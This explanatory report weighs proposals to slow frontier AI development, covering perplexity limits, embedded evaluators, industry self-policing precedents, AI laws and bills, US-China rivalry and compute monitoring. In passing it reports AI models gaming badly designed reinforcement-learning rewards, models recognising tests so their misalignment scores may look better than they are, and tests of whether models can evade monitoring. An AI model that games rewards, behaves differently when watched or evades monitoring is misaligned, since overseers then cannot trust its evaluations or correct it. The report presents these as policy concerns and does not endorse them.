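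Jared Kaplan focused on that last weakness in his 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, praised OpenAI for sharing its data, and wrote that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

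| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, but their perplexity is almost identical. The 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, and much of it comes from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

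Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, citing Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 were changed to give the correct token a probability of one in a million one time in a hundred, its score would rise to 0.83, well outside the range that worries Pachocki. Inspectors who could examine the model and its training data would probably notice, but someone who saw only the published score would not.

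He also worried that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pretraining had slightly lower scores for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the larger models were also better at recognising tests, so part of this improvement may not be real. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the time below a limit to find better ways to train models.

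These objections are decisive against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. The examples also come from a period when pretraining mattered unusually little. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that the company's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, but has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. A limit would therefore restrain developers more today than it would have in 2024. Larsen and colleagues considered the simplest version, in which developers would not train any model to a lower perplexity for a few months, and judged it good but weaker than other pacing proposals.

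Kaplan would combine capability scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also embed outside auditors and require a wait before companies use a new model to build its successor. Since OpenAI also wants other measurements alongside perplexity, the two companies are closer to agreement than their public argument suggests. But Pachocki said publishing such scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands, and that kind of knowledge makes the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*.

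### What outside evaluators have been able to see

By the end of November, Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. OpenAI has announced "at least some form of" the same arrangement, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The best evidence of what such access can achieve is METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began a month before Amodei's essay and was not designed to verify a slowdown.

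Besides test scores and data on compute, METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for its future models. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. In return, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on material Anthropic had removed.

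Those terms might suit an agreement between rivals better than they suited the public, because a competitor only needs to know whether Anthropic stayed within the limit, and METR could report that without revealing trade secrets. Evaluators with the same records could also confirm when a training run started, which would answer Tech Trenches' objection to Anthropic's delay. They could check whether the work Anthropic exempts from its 14-day wait as safety research is safety research.

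For this to reassure anyone, evaluators would need similar access at every company, the trust of every company, and the right to report a breach without the company's permission. METR has examined one developer in depth, on terms that developer accepted, and has published nothing comparable about other developers' research. Its work on OpenAI included a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but that kind of investigation looks at an incident after it happens rather than checking safeguards beforehand.

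### How nuclear operators and chemical makers policed themselves

Two American industries set up schemes to police themselves after a disaster, with very different results. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. They did so, the political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because another accident at any plant could turn the public against every utility, so each had a stake in how well the others ran their plants.

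INPO sent teams of engineers, some of them borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant and grade it from 1 to 5. It kept the reports confidential, but chief executives learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and those with bad grades had to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership. The average reactor shut down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, but only about once a year by the early 1990s. INPO wasn't responsible for all of that improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period and operators gained experience.

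The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure relied on the threat of action by the regulator. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and within months the company's two top executives had left.

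The chemical industry started a scheme called Responsible Care in the United States in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association pledged to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with their neighbours, but no outsider checked whether they did and the association did not punish those who failed. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They found that members reduced their toxic emissions, relative to their size and industry, more slowly than non-members. Using later data, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that joining raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside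 the scheme.

The same two economists also found that Responsible Care cut accidents by about 69 per cent. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and draws publicity, whereas the harm from steady emissions falls mostly on the neighbours. Companies seem to have kept the part of the promise that served their own interests. Similarly, AI companies might be much more willing to cooperate to stop agents from breaking into their own systems than to give up a profitable model.

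Government regulators oversaw both industries, but only the nuclear regulator closely watched the same conduct as the private scheme and could close a plant because of it. That let INPO make a threat it could not have made on its own. A utility also couldn't escape oversight by leaving INPO, since the Commission's rules applied to everyone.

Unlike AI companies, most nuclear utilities also had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing what they knew. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling but warned that oil companies compete and guard their technology. AI companies compete even more intensely than oil companies do.

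### What the companies have not settled

The AI proposals include no numerical limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, and that Microsoft's AI chief considers the laboratories' scores not directly comparable. One OpenAI model has already reached about 0.76, and Pachocki expects new dangers at 0.70 and below. A first limit meant to prevent those dangers would have to fall in the narrow range between the two scores, which leaves little time to agree on how to measure them.

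No company has named a common verifier either. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Pachocki's proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would check. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* found the same gap in Altman and Brockman's essay. The essay also gives governments no specific role and doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

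Private penalties are hard to design. The most effective penalty would be for chip makers and cloud providers to stop supplying a company that raced, and Nvidia has signed the accord, so this is at least conceivable. But antitrust law is also hostile to group boycotts. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had refused to supply shops selling copied designs. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it might punish a company that broke its public promise. But a promise of "robust internal controls" is so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. A president who tells companies to police themselves is also a much weaker threat than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was, though Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

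Developers outside the agreement could still race ahead. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American models and methods. If Chinese laboratories kept their current pace, a complete American halt would erase the lead in about half a year. But they would have less to copy during a slowdown and would probably slow down too, so ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' compute or methods to shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

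American companies would have room for a modest joint slowdown if they thought their lead was big enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

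## Can governments slow frontier AI?

A government can bind every developer in its territory to the same limit, which would remove much of the mistrust that keeps companies racing. The usual difficulty is timing. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

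In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He also explained why Anthropic had until then asked mainly for disclosure rules. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to bring dangers such as biological weapons but couldn't tell what form they would take, so a detailed law might have missed the real risks. Anthropic's own safety policies had run into the same trouble, and he warned that requirements that turn out to matter little can end up taking 95 per cent of the effort. A company can revise its policy more easily than a legislature can revise a law.

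The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which came out 19 months later. Legislators had to add those rules during the negotiations.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggested that companies publish rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release products, because research on AI risks could take decades to mature. Governments would encourage the revisions instead of waiting or setting the details themselves. But companies can also weaken their commitments when they revise them. Fourteen months after the article appeared, Anthropic, which Karnofsky had since joined, dropped its promise to pause.

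Some parts of government can act faster than Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, three months after the White House Accord. But executive orders are as easy to withdraw as to issue. Texas halted environmental permits for data centres in September and resumed them in November.

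### What the laws in force require

The EU has the strongest law in force. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Models trained with more than 10^25 calculations are presumed to be in this group. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and to make them withdraw a model from the European market. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were also due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until at least December 2027.

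American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

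None of the state laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. The EU can take a model off sale, which costs the developer revenue but doesn't stop it from training. Fines of $1 million are tiny for companies that spend billions on a single project.

Disclosure can still help, because lawmakers can't set a sensible limit without knowing what the companies are building. How much it helps depends on how willing the companies are to comply. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own separate policy, and he suspects an unwilling company could game any required report without much difficulty.

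### Proposals that would limit the pace

In his June essay, Amodei asked for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block the release of any model that failed safety tests. By the end of November he wanted a law that went much further. Its five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail, are risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Developers would have to assess a frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it, and regulators could block any of these steps. The law would apply only to frontier companies.

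The speed limit would stop a company from using a much more capable model to develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The progress lost to such a wait would grow as AI does more of the research. If AI makes research m times as fast, a wait of W days costs at most

W · (1 − 1/m)

days of progress.

| Speed-up from AI (m) | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
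|---|---|---|
| 1.58, METR's estimate for Anthropic | 22 days | 33 days |
| 3 | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore tighten automatically as the danger grows, so legislators could pass it without forecasting how quickly that will happen. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said Claude led 3 per cent of the work of building a new model in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. He thought models might train their successors without human oversight as early as 2027 if nobody intervened.

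Under the pacing principle, regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he proposed no thresholds.

Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI, and all of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive, since it sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which they think would effectively write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to controlling the pace of AI development. It would place government evaluators inside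 companies, make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. In that time, METR's time horizon would grow about 6-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 70-fold if it doubled every 89 days. A law designed for the models available when it passed would therefore first apply to very different ones, so the power to adjust the limit may matter more than the limit Congress first sets.

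Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes their definition, which covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems able to dominate people, for example by overthrowing the government. The first part is hard to apply because models already surpass people at some kinds of mathematics but fall short at much ordinary work, so whether they match human performance depends on which tasks are counted. Casar has also described the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", a different test that regulators might be unable to apply until a company had already built the system. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts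 think Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's slowdown plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Strongest effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, partly postponed | Can take a model off the European market |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | In force or starting in January 2027 | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Can block a dangerous model |
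| MONITOR Act | Bill | Can refuse approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Amodei's principles | Outline in an essay | Slows each generation and can block training |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Announced | Sets a permanent ceiling |

### What happened to earlier attempts

California nearly adopted a binding rule in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and Amodei expressed mixed feelings about it in two public letters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying it covered only the most expensive models and might give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's disclosure requirement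 but dropped its ban on release.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that, like California's original bill, barred unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it into something closer to California's disclosure law before signing it. Both states ended up requiring companies to disclose information about their models, without the proposed power to block a release. It is unclear how much company lobbying influenced either governor. There were also serious arguments against early, detailed rules, some of which Amodei shared.

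AI companies and their investors have also begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI regulation.

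The longest fight has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and in July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have preempted state laws on developing AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, scrutinised or criticised its preemption clause.

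Supporters of federal preemption argue that fifty sets of state rules would burden companies without making anyone safer. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, proposed a three-year "learning period" in which states could not pass certain AI laws. Developers would have to disclose their safety practices, and courts would deal with harm under ordinary liability law. In three years, AI time horizons would double five times on METR's slower trend and twelve times on the faster one.

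The politics shifted during 2026. None of the three bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey early in the year found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. So the companies' spending has not secured federal preemption of state laws, but opponents of regulation can still get their way by delaying new laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte's draft had been split into 11 bills for up to eight committees and that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

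### Do the leading companies want rules that protect them?

When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The suspicion behind his question is that they want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford, or weak rules that replace strict ones. Industry leaders have supported rules that could benefit them before, as DuPont did when it backed limits on CFCs while well placed to sell the substitutes.

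Scientific American describes sceptics who read Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement as business strategy, a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing towards it. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned of a federal standard written by industry that would require a little transparency and stop states from requiring more. They cite as a precedent Washington state's facial recognition law, which Microsoft supported and which made audits optional when many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology.

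Anthropic answers that its rules would spare small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic also proposed assigning evaluators to companies so that no company could choose a lenient one.

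The answer is convincing about start-ups. Whether the rules would protect the leaders from one another depends on the type of rule. If every company pauses at once, the leader keeps its lead, but a ceiling lets rivals catch up. A required wait before using a new model in research also slows the leader most, since it has the best model to use. Anthropic's two main proposals for slowing AI, the ceiling and the wait, would therefore tend to hurt Anthropic while it leads, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to entrench itself.

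Preemption is a better test of motives, because every developer gains from a weak federal law that cancels stricter state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's framework described preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors its safety rules would depend on. Anthropic's framework accepted preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the state laws they replaced, and in November Amodei said that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed letting companies escape liability by complying with AI law. On this evidence, the charge fits OpenAI's proposal better than Anthropic's. However, Anthropic's lobbyists had done little to advance the parts of Amodei's programme that would slow the company down.

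### Would rival states stop too?

Both Washington and Beijing rejected Amodei's September plan. Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Beijing had some reason to think so, since Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept denying it advanced chips. Rivals rarely accept a proposal that locks in one side's lead, as the Baruch Plan showed in 1946.

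The two governments rejected a slowdown but still cooperated on AI in a limited way. Later in September Xi visited Washington, and the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it gives each government some practice in telling the other about failures.

How much the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead over China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports the most quoted sign that this lead is disappearing, a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The figures come from a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Its scores have no natural zero, so percentage differences between them mean little.

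Estimates in months are more useful. ChinaTalk put America's lead over China at six to seven months. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a gap of the same size in cybersecurity between the best models overall and the best downloadable ones, which are Chinese. In December, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from general test scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best American models on sale. American companies also have better unreleased models, which Sellitto said can be weeks or even a couple of months ahead of what the public knows about.

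A lead lasts longer if the leader slows down than if it stops. If American companies improve at a fraction f of their normal speed and Chinese companies continue as before, a lead of L months lasts

L / (1 − f)

months. A six-month lead would last six months if American work stopped, a year at half speed and two and a half years at 80 per cent. Take a company that brings out a new generation every six months and loses 33 days each time to a 90-day wait. It would be working at about 85 per cent of its old speed, and a six-month lead would last more than three years. Rivalry with China is therefore a strong argument against a long American halt and a weak one against the speed limit Amodei proposes. His wait would use up the lead faster if AI came to do most of the research, but by then people would also have more reason to want it.

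#### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Amodei called the controls a major contributor to the American lead. Nobody has measured their effect cleanly, because we can't observe what Chinese companies would have built without them. The best evidence comes from the companies they target, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

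The controls also have gaps. Smugglers get chips into China, Chinese companies can rent computing power in foreign data centres, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 is a generation behind Blackwell and much worse at running AI agents. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills to tighten the controls. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to reveal their location. He also wants to restrict China's remote access to data centres.

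Controls can't stop Chinese developers from learning from American models and published methods. ChinaTalk estimates that the American lead would be about twice as long without this learning. If that is right, better protection of models and methods could roughly double the lead.

#### The case against deregulating to win

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the idea that a country gains security by dropping its safety rules. He argues that this would be true only if the country could keep the lead it gained, regulation slowed innovation a good deal, and racing made the country safer overall. He thinks all three conditions fail because other countries soon copy an advance, clear rules can encourage investment, and AI built without safeguards gives hostile states and terrorists new tools for hacking, propaganda and biological weapons.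 He fears that in the long run, racing countries would deploy AI that nobody can control.

His point about lasting leads is strong for ordinary progress. It is weaker if AI comes to do most AI research, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. His second point can't help anyone who wants to slow AI down, because rules that don't slow innovation wouldn't do that. The evidence on drug approval also suggests that strict rules do slow innovation. The argument works better for audits and liability than for limits on the pace of AI development.

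The third point matters most. If racing harms the racer as well as everyone else, the countries are in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But Abiri's evidence that AI is dangerous gives neither country reason to believe the other will slow down. A government that accepted everything he says might still race if it couldn't see what its rival was doing.

### How to monitor a limit on AI training

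Governments could observe each other's AI development because of the hardware it needs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how an international limit might work. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. A handful of factories make nearly all of these chips, using memory and machines from a few suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Counting chips does not require examining a model, whereas testing a model's abilities depends on the developer's cooperation and on the model behaving as it normally does during the test.

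Under Barnett's plan, states would first agree to limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model. They would move every chip cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to make sure they went there too. Monitoring equipment would check that the chips were running existing models, which the plan allows, and not training forbidden ones. States would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and each would let the others verify compliance on its territory.

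The last step, verifying compliance, is the hardest. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Satellite images, power use and sales records could reveal much without anyone entering a building. But they can't show exactly what a chip is calculating, and states may hide chips in military sites they won't open. The equipment for telling training from ordinary use exists only as prototypes, and it would have to withstand tampering by a government. If states couldn't trust it, inspectors could instead check that chips were switched off, but then nobody could use them.

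Inspectors would find Amodei's speed limit harder to verify than a cap on compute. To know whether a company is using its newest model to design the next one, they would have to see what its staff and AI agents are working on each day. Embedded evaluators might manage this in an American company, but China and the United States would both be unlikely to allow foreign inspectors that access. The capability thresholds Amodei prefers would be similarly hard to verify between rival countries, though within one country they are more precise than a compute cap, which would also stop harmless large models.

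Amodei accepted that verifying compliance would be a serious challenge, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that he thought the higher forms of global agreement were unlikely. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex process of arms control.

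### Why the chance to set a limit may be shrinking

Barnett's main claim is that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. He lists 15 developments that would weaken this ability and judges how easily governments could undo each one. The table gives the most important developments.

| Development | How it weakens a limit | Could governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|
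| Chips spread to many owners | Inspectors can't find them all | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train across many small sites | Each site stays below the size that inspectors monitor | With difficulty |
| Algorithms improve | Dangerous models need fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| People and businesses come to depend on AI | Voters and companies resist restraint | With difficulty |
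| States refuse inspections | No state can trust the others | Yes |

Inspections of large computing sites would become less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and inspectors ignore any site with fewer than 100, the requirement would have to fall 1,000-fold before someone could train the model unnoticed. That would take about six years at 3-fold a year, three years at 10-fold and 20 months at 60-fold. Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but they would have to monitor ever smaller sites, eventually including ordinary offices.

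Restricting research would slow progress in AI methods, and so would limiting compute, since researchers need compute to test new ones. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would require some restriction on research. Such a restriction would be easier to enforce now, while few people can advance the frontier, than after AI can do their work.

Finished models pose a different kind of danger, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Once such a model has been trained, inspectors would have to watch every small group of chips that could run it. A state that deleted its own copy would have no way to prove to others that it had done so.

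Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a harmful successor. METR estimates that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so models that meet his definition may already exist. If so, a limit on training would no longer be enough, and governments would also need to monitor how companies use the models they have.

He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, which weakens his argument because he could have given the same warning in almost any recent year. Some trends are also making regulation easier. The largest AI data centres are becoming bigger and easier to see, and American politicians have become much more willing to regulate. But most of his immediate recommendations require little sacrifice. He wants governments to locate existing chips, build tracking into new ones, keep chip manufacturing concentrated,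 learn what the companies are developing, and start exchanging information with China, none of which would slow AI today.

### What the option to stop is worth

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) explain why a government might slow a technology without knowing whether it is dangerous. People learn about a technology by expanding it and also by waiting, since some harms take time to appear. Waiting delays the benefits, but nobody can fully undo an expansion. A government that goes slowly can still stop at a low level if it finds evidence of harm.

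An invented example shows when slowing a technology is worthwhile. The technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. At full speed, it brings a benefit of 10 a year if safe and a loss of 40 a year if dangerous. At half speed, the benefit is 5 and the loss is 10. The government can move from half speed to full speed later but can't slow down again.

| Plan over two years | If safe | If dangerous | Average |
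|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed from the start | 20 | −80 | 10 |
| Half speed for a year, then full speed regardless | 15 | −50 | 8.5 |
| Half speed for a year, then full speed unless danger has appeared | 15 | −20 | 11.5 |

Going slowly is the best plan if the year reveals the danger and the worst if it reveals nothing. It breaks even when a year of waiting has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a real danger. For this reason, Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023 but wants to slow down now, since he thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause was premature.

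They prove that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator changes as evidence comes in. The guarantee holds whatever the company privately knows and even if the company cares too little about harm to others. The cap stops a company from gambling on faster expansion but lets it go slower if it has seen something worrying. With a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to keep at every later date, so companies would gain nothing by waiting for the regulator to give in.

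Amodei's extendable wait resembles such a limit, though it controls how companies use a model, not how capable the next one may be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how it would be enforced. Their model also has only one company and one regulator, with no rival abroad. If another country keeps advancing, slowing down at home preserves the option to stop only while the home country leads, unless the two countries can monitor each other.
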